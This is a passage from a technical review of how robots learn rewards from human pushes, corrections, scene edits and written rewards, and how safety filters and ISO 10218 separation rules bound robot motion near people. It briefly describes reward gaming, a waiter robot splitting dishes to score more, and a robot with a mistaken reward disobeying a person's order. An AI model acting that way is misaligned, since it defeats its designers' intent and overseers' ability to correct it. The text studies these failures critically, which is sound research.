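| CQL | 36.4% (11.05 s) | 82.6% (10.86 s) | 95.4% (11.18 s) |
| TD3BC | 82.4% (13.70 s) | 62.2% (16.74 s) | 90.6% (11.90 s) |

The reward based on written criteria produced the most successful runs with every algorithm, but with IQL it beat the hand-written reward by only six runs in 500, which could easily be chance. It did not produce the fastest robot with IQL or CQL. Its consistency is more convincing than its lead, because results with the other two rewards varied widely between algorithms. However, a run counted as successful if the robot arrived without a collision or timeout, and the collision and progress criteria reward almost exactly that. The tests did not measure how close the robot came to people or how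 people felt around it. A TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, also reached its target among five real pedestrians, which shows that the policy can run on hardware.

### A push as evidence

People can compare robot motions before work starts, so the comparisons don't interrupt it. But a person standing next to a robot arm that is about to carry a full mug over her laptop would rather push the arm away. Most controllers for such arms treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way while she pushes and then returns to its plan. On the next run, it passes over the laptop again.

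*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats a person's push on the robot as information about the reward. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues developed the method further in 2022.

The robot starts with the trajectory that is best under its current weights θ. When someone pushes it, it estimates the whole motion the person intended, since the push covers only a moment. For each feature, it subtracts the value in the planned motion from the value in the intended one, multiplies the difference by the step size α, and adds the result to the feature's weight. It then replans the rest of the motion with the new weights. If the person pushed the arm further from the laptop, the weight on distance from laptops rises, and the arm keeps further away without another push. Avaei and colleagues apply the same weight update to complete demonstrations.

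In the corridor, the robot starts with w = 1 and α = 1, and the weight on time stays fixed. It sets off on route A, and a nurse walking beside it pushes it to route B. Intrusion falls from 2/3 to 1/6, so w rises by 1/2 to 1.5. The robot still prefers route A next time. A second push brings w to 2, where the routes tie. A third brings it to 2.5, after which the robot takes route B by itself.

A push usually changes several features at once. Suppose the reward also has a weight, initially zero, on the distance to the wall, and that route A runs 1.0 metre from the wall and route B runs 0.4 metres from it. After the update, the robot earns 0.6 points for each metre it moves closer to the wall. It would then stay close to the wall in an empty corridor, although the nurse only wanted it to keep away from a person.

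Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) therefore updated only the feature that the push had changed most. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reports that this reduced unintended learning. The reasoning is that a person with one complaint tends to push in the direction that fixes it, and other features change as a side effect. In the example, intrusion falls by 75% and the distance to the wall by 60%, so the robot correctly updates only w. But the result depends on how the designer scales the features. In raw units, intrusion changes by 0.5 and the distance to the wall by 0.6, so the robot would update the wrong feature. A person with two complaints also has to make at least two pushes.

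Avaei and colleagues point out that in the main earlier user studies of these methods, including those by Bajcsy, Losey and their colleagues, the experimenter told participants which preference to teach. Such a study can show that people can teach a robot a given preference, but not that the robot learns preferences people hold themselves. In the study by Avaei and colleagues, participants guided the arm according to their own preferences and reported low mental and physical workload, though one person with a strict preference about height gave three rounds of feedback in the first layout. This method needs a complete guided motion instead of a brief push, but it can learn preferences about speed, which the earlier push-based methods could not.

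### When people step in

The update above uses how a person changes the motion but not when she intervenes. If she lets the arm travel halfway across the table before stopping it, the first half was presumably acceptable to her, or at least not bad enough to interrupt.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn both a correction and its timing into comparisons. They reuse 876 corrections from an earlier study in which 120 people supervised a Kinova arm picking up and placing objects. They infer from the correction that the corrected motion was better than what the robot had planned to do next, and they make this comparison either once for the whole motion or at 30 matched points along it. They infer from the timing that each moment before the intervention was better than the next, reasoning that the motion was getting worse until the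 person intervened. An alternative version lets the value rise to a peak before it falls.

A neural network then learns a value for each state that fits these comparisons. Nobody can observe a person's true values, so the researchers used two indirect tests. The first is to predict where the person wanted the object to go, and its score is the mismatch between the network's map of likely goals and a target map centred on the true goal. The second is to predict how many seconds remain until the person steps in. Lower scores are better on both tests.

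| Learned from | Goal mismatch | Error in forecasting the correction (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, compared once | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Correction, compared point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Timing, value falling throughout | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Timing, value peaking and then falling | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The correction predicts the goal better than its timing does. Timing is better at predicting when the next correction will come, with an error about a fifth smaller than that of the point-by-point correction. Timing alone also locates the goal fairly well, which is surprising because it contains no information about what the person did after stepping in. Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the two best versions. On each test, the combination did about as well as the better of the two, with no significant difference, and it still performed well on people whose corrections the network had never seen. There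 is therefore little sign that combining the two sources improves either prediction, but it allows one system to make both.

A linear value function, the kind of weighted sum used in most work on pushes, did badly here. With it, the goal mismatch for the point-by-point correction rose from 0.07 to 1.57. Wang and Fitzgerald described the motion by features such as its legibility and its distance to the goal. How much a person minds a change in one feature may well depend on the others, and a weighted sum of the features cannot represent that.

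The forecasting test is easier than a robot's real situation. It covers only runs in which someone stepped in, so it doesn't show whether the method can predict if a correction is coming at all. It also gives the network the true goal. An error of nearly a second is large near people, since in the corridor a robot and a walker close the last 1.2 metres in half a second. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so they haven't shown whether people would have to correct it less often.

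### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

With the one-feature rule, the robot still has to guess which effect of a push the person cared about. Ngui and colleagues avoid this guess by having the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion in *extended reality*, where a headset shows virtual objects, and the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, the edit can only be about the object the person moved.

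Such edits can also express preferences that nobody could convey by moving the robot, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop wherever the arm is. The person can also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the preference depends on the cup's contents.

A network learns from each edit a feature whose value falls steadily as the scene goes from bad to acceptable. Ngui and colleagues tested this on a scene with a laptop and a harmless cup beside it. When the examples were robot motions, all their networks marked the area around both objects as bad, although only the laptop mattered. When the examples were edits that moved the laptop away, one network learned a nearly correct feature, while two others marked too wide an area around the laptop. An older method, which receives too little information about the scene, failed. The experiment shows that edits contain the missing information.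 It does not show whether ordinary users would make suitable edits or enjoy making them, because the researchers produced all the examples themselves.

In the corridor, a nurse wearing the headset could slide a virtual pedestrian away from the robot's path until the pass looked acceptable to her. This edit would not change the robot's distance to the wall, so the robot could not learn from it to hug the wall. Because travel time would also stay the same, the edit would show that space matters but not how many seconds of travel it is worth. Ngui and colleagues plan to recover weights from edits that stop as soon as the motion becomes acceptable. Until that works, a designer who wants w has to ask people to choose between routes that differ in time.

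### What an answer costs and what it tells

In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparison questions. After one demonstration and 10 questions, a robot had learned the reward as well as a robot without the demonstration had after 20 questions on the Fetch arm, 30 on the driving task and 35 on a lunar lander. A computer with access to the true reward produced the demonstrations. On the arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because they made the robot confident in the wrong reward weights.

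The researchers also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions is at least as good as the reverse. A demonstration gives the robot the same amount of information whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one.

The time people spend doesn't follow the same order. Participants took 16.5 seconds on average to guide Avaei and colleagues' arm by hand. Choosing between two clips takes perhaps ten seconds, but people may wait much longer for the computer to produce the next pair. A push takes a second or two and adds little work, because the person already wanted to change something. Providing the timing of the push takes no further effort. Scene edits need a headset and a virtual copy of the room, and nobody has yet measured how long ordinary users take to make them.

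Much of this effort can be wasted if the robot doesn't visibly learn. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and concluded that teachers judge whether a robot is learning mainly from how it behaves. In some studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, yet people exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. The sample is small and comes from the reference list of one earlier publication, but the corridor example shows a similar problem. With α = 1, the nurse's first push changes w from 1 to 1.5 and the robot takes route A again, so the push seems to her to have done nothing. A larger step would show her a result sooner, but it would also let one careless push change the robot's behaviour.

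People also differ in which of these answers they can safely give. Pushing a robot means standing within reach of a moving machine, which is reasonable for a light arm at a workbench but not for a heavy cart moving at walking speed. A correction also comes only after the robot has started to do something wrong, so by the time the nurse pushes the robot away from a patient in the corridor, it has already come too close to him. Comparisons can be made before the robot meets anyone, and the patient could answer them from a chair if someone asked him.

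## Treating the written reward as uncertain evidence

Demonstrations, comparisons and pushes are evidence about an unwritten reward. Most robots, however, start with a written reward and maximise it exactly as written. Some researchers argue that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence too, because its designer had particular situations in mind and may have left out anything those situations didn't contain.

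In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes how a company might develop a robot that tidies living rooms. The company fills a warehouse with mock homes and hires roboticists to adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. The robot then goes into real homes, which contain things the warehouse did not. The roboticists' work shows little beyond the fact that the reward produces good behaviour in the warehouse.

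A written reward can leave out very ordinary preferences. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for each dish it serves, with earlier points worth more. It might track dirt over the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine in its hurry, keep serving through a power cut, or split dishes into smaller ones to serve more. Better sensors would not prevent this, because a waiter that foresaw these results perfectly would still score highest by acting this way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that people could spell out their preferences given enough time, but that with almost no time they are unsure which written reward matches those preferences.

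### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues turn the argument into a calculation. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. Her test maps contain no other terrain. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. A reward that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

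The method assumes that a designer is likelier to write a proxy reward if it produces behaviour she truly wants in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights she wrote, w* is the list she truly wants, and M̃ is the training environment. φ̃ holds the average features of the robot's motion when it pursues w̃ in that environment, and β measures how good she is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

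P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β × w*·φ̃) / Z̃(w*)] × P(w*)

The normalising term Z̃(w*) adds up exp(β × w*·φ̃) over every proxy she might have written.

In the corridor, suppose the robot starts out treating true values of w = 0, 1 and 4 as equally likely. The designer chose between two proxies, w̃ = 0 and w̃ = 4, and wrote w̃ = 0. If she tested them in an empty building, both produced the same motion, so each true w makes her choice equally likely. If she tested them with a person in the corridor, the first produced route A and the second route B, so her choice is some evidence that she prefers route A. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

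| True w | Before seeing the reward | Tested in an empty building | Tested with a person present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A reward tuned in an empty building therefore gives no evidence about w, even when the designer typed in a zero.

The normalising term is easy to compute for two proxies, but real designers choose from infinitely many lists of weights, and each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other borrows the normalising term from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which sums over trajectories. In effect, the robot in this second version works out how it would have behaved in the training environment, treats that behaviour as if a person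 had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A range of possible rewards doesn't by itself make a robot careful. If the robot maximises the expected reward, it behaves as though the average weights were correct. After the test in the empty building, the average w is 1.67, which is below 2, so the robot takes route A.

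Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weight lists from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst score across the sample is highest. In the corridor, both routes score worst at w = 4, where route A scores −12.67 and route B scores −11.67. The robot takes route B and gives the person room because the designer's tests did not rule out a large w.

The worst case also depends on where each feature has its zero, which is often arbitrary. Suppose an engineer measures intrusion relative to route A. Route A then costs 10 whatever w is, and route B costs 11 − w/2. Route B's worst case is now 11, at w = 0, so the robot takes route A, even though each w still represents the same preferences. The planner therefore needs a meaningful reference point. Of the three that the researchers tried, the average features from the training environment worked best in a preliminary comparison.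 Because the building was empty, this puts the zero at no intrusion in the corridor example, and the robot takes route B again.

The researchers tested the method on simulated grid maps and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout the training maps, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In both versions, the robot that treated the reward as evidence avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally.

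A harder version of the experiment removed the feature that identified lava. Each terrain produced 50 noisy numbers, and the intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The simulated designer either fitted a reward directly to 1,000 examples of these three terrains or trained a classifier to recognise them and assigned rewards to its output. With the direct fit, results were similar to those in the simpler versions. The classifier made the problem much harder for every method because it had to label lava as one of the three familiar terrains before the robot could evaluate it. A robot working near people could have the same problem if its classifier recognises only walls, floors and carts and the robot encounters a person lying down.

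### Getting more evidence from the designer

A designer's final choice of reward shows which behaviour she thinks is best in her tests, but not how she ranks the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with software that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the software picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, without noticing that the reward has no penalty for overnight flights. The paper's method reveals the missing preference by asking her to choose between two rewards, one of which would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight.

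The software chooses each question for its information gain, as in the work on comparing motions. Small questions also make the normalising term quick to compute, because it covers only the few rewards on offer. In simulation, even randomly chosen small questions outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and actively chosen ones did better still. The answers came from a program that followed the noisily rational model, so the experiments don't show how well people would handle such questions.

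The method can't learn about anything missing from the training environment. A designer who compares w = 1 with w = 4 in an empty building sees the same motion both times, so somebody has to think of putting a person in the test.

Designers usually do test in several settings, and they find it tedious to write one reward that works in all of them, since a change that fixes one setting often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each setting. The robot treats each one as independent evidence about a common true reward θ:

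P(θ | all proxies) ∝ P(θ) × P(proxy 1 | θ, setting 1) × … × P(proxy N | θ, setting N)

Suppose a designer writes w = 3 for the usual corridor, where the robot takes route B, the wider route, even though it takes one second longer. In a second corridor, where the wider route takes ten seconds longer, she writes w = 0, and the robot takes the closer route. The two values contradict each other, but a single value of w could produce both behaviours. If she chose well both times, we can infer from the first corridor that the true w is above 2 and from the second that it is below 20.

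Ratner and colleagues ran two online user studies, one with 30 people and grid maps and the other with 60 people and a simulated seven-jointed arm. For the arm, participants used sliders to set weights on its distances from a vase, a table, and a person's head and torso. On average across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each setting took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them. The resulting robot lost 69.8% less of the true reward in new settings, and people rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use.

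In further experiments on grid maps, the method's advantage was clearest when each setting contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every setting contained all five, people had to balance them all at once with either method, and the two did about equally well. The saving in time was significant with five settings but not with three, seven or nine. The researchers also showed participants the motion they were supposed to produce, but real designers have to decide for themselves how close an arm should come to somebody's head, which may well be the harder part.

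### What a room reveals about the people in it

A robot can find some of the missing preferences without asking anybody. If a vase has stood unbroken in the middle of a busy room for years, the people who live there have presumably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, have a robot infer a reward from the state in which it finds a room. For each candidate reward θ, it adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led to the current state s₀:

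P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past actions and states ending in s₀ | θ)

The robot looks for the reward parameters θ that make the observed state s₀ most likely. Someone who wasn't avoiding the vase would probably have broken it while crossing the room, so the robot infers from the intact vase that the reward penalises broken vases. Carpets look the same whether or not people care about walking on them, so the robot infers little about carpets.

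The main alternative is to penalise the robot for changing things, but this also discourages changes that people want. In one small simulated world, a toy train needed fresh batteries. Shah and colleagues' robot saw that someone had used up a battery and that the train was running, so it kept the train supplied. Two robots with penalties for side effects let the train stop when the written reward didn't include it. In another world, the robot found apples in a basket and started harvesting more, though its written reward was zero everywhere.

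The method failed when the vase stood far from the person's usual path. She wouldn't have broken it even if she didn't care about it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked through it. The inferred reward can also conflict with the written one. A messy room suggests that nobody minds mess, even if the owner has just asked the robot to clean. Shah and colleagues add the two rewards together, with a weight they tune by hand.

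For motion near people, the larger problem is that most discomfort leaves no trace. A corridor looks the same whether people passed each other 0.4 metres or 1.0 metre apart. A robot can infer from the state of a room that it should protect vases, but that state gives it hardly any evidence about w.

The original method also needs hand-written features and a complete model of how the world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned versions and reproduced specific movement skills in simulated bodies from a single observed state.

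### When it pays to ask

If the reward is uncertain, the robot has a reason to get help from someone who knows more about it. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of this situation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the model and called it by the paper's title. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each, that together earn the most reward on average. Inverse reward design is a short assistance game in which the person writes a proxy reward and the robot then acts in a new place.

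Questions have no special status in the game. The robot asks when it expects the answer to be worth more than the delay. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, works this out for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person veto it. The gain from waiting for the person is

gain = E[π(u) × u] − max(E[u], 0)

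where u is how much better the action is for the person than the alternative, and π(u) is the probability that she allows it.

In the corridor, let the robot propose route A and take route B if a nurse vetoes it. Route A is better by u = 1 − w/2 seconds, which is 1, 0.5 or −1 for w = 0, 1 or 4. If these are equally likely, route A is better by 0.17 seconds on average, so a robot that doesn't ask will take it. The gain from asking depends on how reliable the nurse is:

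| Nurse's answers | Gain if the robot is unsure of w | Gain if the robot is sure that w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.33 s | 0 s |
| β = 3 | 0.27 s | −0.05 s |
| β = 1 | 0.09 s | −0.27 s |
| Coin toss | −0.08 s | −0.50 s |

Hadfield-Menell proves that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who never errs, and does strictly better if it thinks its action might turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the reward gains nothing by deferring to a perfect supervisor and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. His example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

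Even a perfect answer is worth only a third of a second per pass here, so a question that takes a nurse ten seconds is worthwhile only if the answer applies to more than about 30 similar passes, or about 110 with β = 1. A delivery robot should therefore ask about w before it starts its rounds, because the answer will apply to everyone it passes. Stopping to ask in front of each person would take more time than it saved. This calculation counts only the robot's uncertainty about w, and a question that might prevent an injury would be worth far more.

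People can also choose their actions for what the robot will infer from them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what happens when a robot ignores this. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the person's only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good. A robot that assumes the person is simply building, with no thought for what it might infer, can reach at most this confidence in the first shape after seeing a block at the side:

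2b / (1 + b)

where b is its initial confidence. If b is 0.3, the limit is 0.46, so the robot still favours the second shape and goes on to finish it. No move by the person can prevent this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person picks moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, where it couldn't be mistaken, so a block at the side must mean the first.

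### Computation, missing features and caution

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider the general problem too time-consuming for a robot to solve while it works. Their own shortcut is exact only where a single move can reveal the goal. Learned approximations have handled much larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used around ten possible rewards or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant learn over repeated rounds,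 with a guarantee relative to a fixed fraction of the best joint performance.

A robot with a bad list of candidate rewards can misjudge what a person wants, however fast its computer is. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes simulations in which a person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot weighed each order against what it had inferred about her preferences. Irrelevant extra features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out. But when features that mattered to the person were missing, the robot could become confident in a wrong estimate of her preferences and might disobey even her first order. He concludes that a robot should just obey, at least for a long initial period, unless its designers have good reason to think they have identified the relevant features. A robot may sometimes be able to detect that none of its candidates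 fits, as discussed later.

A designer who forgot to penalise closeness to people may also have forgotten to measure it, and then the robot has no weight w on closeness to be uncertain about. The harder lava experiments partly address this, because a reward defined on raw observations can penalise something that nobody named. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This protects against more kinds of mistake, but someone still has to decide how much correlation is enough.

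Planning for the worst case can also make a robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In *Risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, a gridworld project posted on an online forum, the cautious planner's results were less uncertain than an ordinary planner's, but it earned less reward until the robot had learned the reward function.

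In the corridor, suppose the robot can also turn back and take an empty passage, which takes 25 seconds. If its candidates for w go up to 100, the worst case for route B is 27.7, so it turns back whenever it sees anyone. If they only go up to 4, it takes route B. The designer's tests in an empty building can't show which range is right, so the robot's behaviour depends entirely on the range somebody gave it at the start.

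That range can come from measurements of people. The ten walkers in the earlier example gave an interval for w from 1.7 to 7.9. At 7.9, the total penalty is 15.3 for route A and 12.3 for route B, so the robot gives the person room without turning back. Inverse reward design then only has to keep a zero set for w in an empty building from overriding other evidence. Follow-up questions can narrow the range further, which matters because robots that stop too often also create problems.

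Most of this evidence comes from simulation. The lava, flight and vase experiments used small artificial worlds, and Ratner and colleagues' participants tuned a simulated arm beside a simulated person. The 2026 block-building task is also simple and was chosen to check a theorem. Related methods have run on physical robots. For example, Bıyık and colleagues taught a Fetch arm through comparisons, but their experiment did not test how much a robot should rely on a reward that an engineer had written for an empty room.

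## Keeping safety as a limit outside the reward

So far, safety has been one term in a sum, so the robot will give some of it up if it gains enough elsewhere. In the corridor, with the weight of 4.8 fitted to the ten walkers, a robot would brush against somebody to avoid a five-second detour. Better evidence about w changes how much the robot must gain before it accepts contact, but a large enough gain will still outweigh the contact. Many safety engineers and control theorists think no gain in reward should justify some outcomes. They want the robot to meet a safety limit first and to maximise its reward only among the actions that remain.

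Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, argues this from forty years in control engineering. He writes that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace approve a system based on what it does when it fails, not how often it succeeds. He would ship a picking robot that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand, but not one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and occasionally does something irreversible. A reward that counts successes would rank the second robot higher. Reichwein has an interest in the conclusion because he runs a company that sells related services, though insurers and plant managers would probably agree that crushing a hand is unacceptable.

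### A limit that holds on average

The mildest version of the idea gives harm a budget of its own. A *constrained Markov decision process* asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ b

where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the harm at that step, b is the budget, and E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. According to Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a large body of work on safe reinforcement learning uses this framework, but it assumes that somebody has already written a good reward for the task itself.

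Suppose the reward in the corridor example counts only speed, harm is 1 for a pass within 0.45 metres and 0 otherwise, and average harm is limited to b = 0.1. The best policy takes route A one time in ten and route B otherwise, for an average of 10.9 seconds. The designer doesn't have to specify how many seconds an intrusion is worth. But the robot still passes about one person in ten at 0.4 metres, which is allowed because the limit applies to the average and not to each pass.

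Limiting only the average harm is a bigger problem when accidents are rare. A robot that does 0.01 units of harm on each of 1,000 passes by a person uses as much of its harm budget as one that does 10 units on a single pass and none on the other 999. A budget of zero avoids this in theory, because harm can't be negative, so the average can be zero only if there is no harm at all. In practice the robot has to estimate the average from experience, and after 1,000 passes without an injury, the true injury rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

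### Checking every moment

A *control barrier function* replaces the average with a condition that the robot must meet at every instant. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The robot may then take only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the robot starts in a safe state and can always find an action that satisfies the inequality, h never becomes negative.

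Suppose a robot drives straight at a person who is standing still. The gap is d, the speed is v, the hardest braking is a, and the robot must never come closer than m. It needs v²/2a to stop, so a suitable function is

h = d − m − v²/2a

If u is the robot's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table uses a = 2.5 metres per second squared, m = 0.25 metres, γ = 2 per second and a speed of 1 metre per second.

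| Gap (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.45 | 0 | −2.5 |

At 0.95 metres the robot may no longer speed up. At 0.45 metres it must brake as hard as it can, and it stops 0.25 metres from the person. With γ = 4 it could hold its speed until 0.70 metres and would then brake more sharply, which is equally safe in theory but probably less pleasant for the person.

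The designer has to find a suitable h. If she had left out the braking distance and used h = d − m, a robot 0.30 metres away at 1 metre per second would count as safe, although it needs 0.20 metres to stop and d − m is only 0.05 metres.

*Reachability analysis* computes the boundary instead of relying on a good guess. It starts from the states that count as a collision and works backwards to find every state from which the robot can't avoid one if the person moves in the worst way the analyst allows. In the example, if the person stands still, these are exactly the states where h is negative. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they can cover 0.64 metres during the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to brake from 1 metre per second, so the boundary at that robot speed moves out from 0.45 to 1.09 metres.

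The analyst also has to decide what counts as a collision. Someone who keeps walking will eventually reach a stopped robot, so if any contact counts, a slow robot has no safe state near a determined pedestrian. The calculation above requires only a gap of 0.25 metres when the robot comes to rest. Computing time is also a difficulty, because the standard method divides the states into a grid, and six variables with 100 values each already make a trillion cells. A barrier function needs no grid, so it suits arms with many joints.

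### A filter on top of any policy

Either kind of boundary can serve as a *safety filter*, a separate controller that checks each action and replaces any that would break the limit. The replacement is usually the permitted action closest to the policy's output. In the braking example, suppose the policy is a neural network that outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The filter allows this at a gap of 1.45 metres, but at 0.70 metres it sends −1.25 metres per second squared to the motors instead. The filter uses the gap, the speed and the quality of the brakes, but no information about the network or the reward used to train it. Engineers can therefore replace the policy without proving the filter again, as long as the robot's body and sensors stay the same.

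How a filter satisfies its limit greatly affects how much work the robot gets done. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares three controllers for an industrial arm that moves objects near a person. Its function h is the smallest gap predicted between the arm and the person during an emergency stop, minus a margin of 0.25 metres. The prediction includes the person's measured acceleration. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, a standard controller that can only slow down along a fixed path completed 41 laps, at an average of 15% of its planned speed. A barrier-function filter that could leave the path completed 994 laps.

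With that filter, the arm also strayed far from its path, and in a factory it could hit a shelf or confuse the worker. A third controller slows the arm and limits how far it may stray. Compared with the free filter, it reduced the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm. All three controllers responded to the same recorded human movements, so the experiment doesn't show how a person would react to an arm that swerves.

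The guarantee also depends on how accurate the measurements are. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the body with a camera and added a radar sensor to check the person's position. When their controller can't find an action that satisfies the limits, for example because of a sensor delay, it brakes as hard as it can.

### The industrial rules

Industrial standards apply the same reasoning to whole installations. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a first part that covers the robot as an incomplete machine and a second that covers complete systems, from integration to decommissioning (ISO, 2025). The 2025 edition was the first major revision in fourteen years, according to Reichwein, and it dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only a particular application can be tested and confirmed as safe. It also incorporated material from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification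 for robots that share space with people. A technical article by IBF Solutions names three ways of sharing space: guiding the robot by hand, *speed and separation monitoring*, which keeps a gap large enough for the robot to stop, and *power and force limiting*, which allows only gentle contact.

The gap in speed and separation monitoring has six terms, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists:

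S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a body part that reaches into the zone before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. Parma and colleagues, who designed their controller for the current standard, combine these allowances into a single margin of 0.25 metres. With their other values and a robot moving at 1 metre per second, the sum is:

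| Part of the gap | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Robot brakes | 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Margin | | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.48 |

This distance is the 1.09 metres from the reachability example plus the distance both parties cover in the 0.15 seconds before the brakes engage. More than half comes from the assumption that the person might walk straight at the robot. The 2026 study of virtual model control assumed a hand moving at 0.8 metres per second and an arm moving at 0.3, and its values give a gap of only about 0.35 metres. That study also reports how long its robot spent inside the required gap, so it used the distance as a tuning target rather than a guarantee.

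The rule counts only the robot's speed towards the person. A robot on route B at 1 metre per second satisfies it all the way past. At the closest point, its speed towards the person is zero, so the required gap shrinks to 1.6 × 0.15 + 0.25, or 0.49 metres. Route A's 0.4 metres is too close even then, so the robot would have to stop and wait. A speed-only robot under this limit therefore takes route B, even with w = 0. But it has no incentive to leave more room than the limit requires, and would pass at 0.5 metres if that saved time. A designer who cares about comfort still needs a term for it in the reward.

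Many installations use a simpler rule, in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field, where the robot must stop if someone enters, and a wider warning field, where it must slow down. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot's speed rises linearly from zero at the inner boundary to normal at the outer one. If the boundaries are at 0.5 and 2 metres, the robot moves at half speed when someone is 1.25 metres away. The paper proposes redrawing the fields from a record of where workers stand, and it compares the old and new layouts by cost, cycle time and floor space. People still weigh space against time, but they do so once, when they draw the fields, and the robot can't change that decision while it is running.

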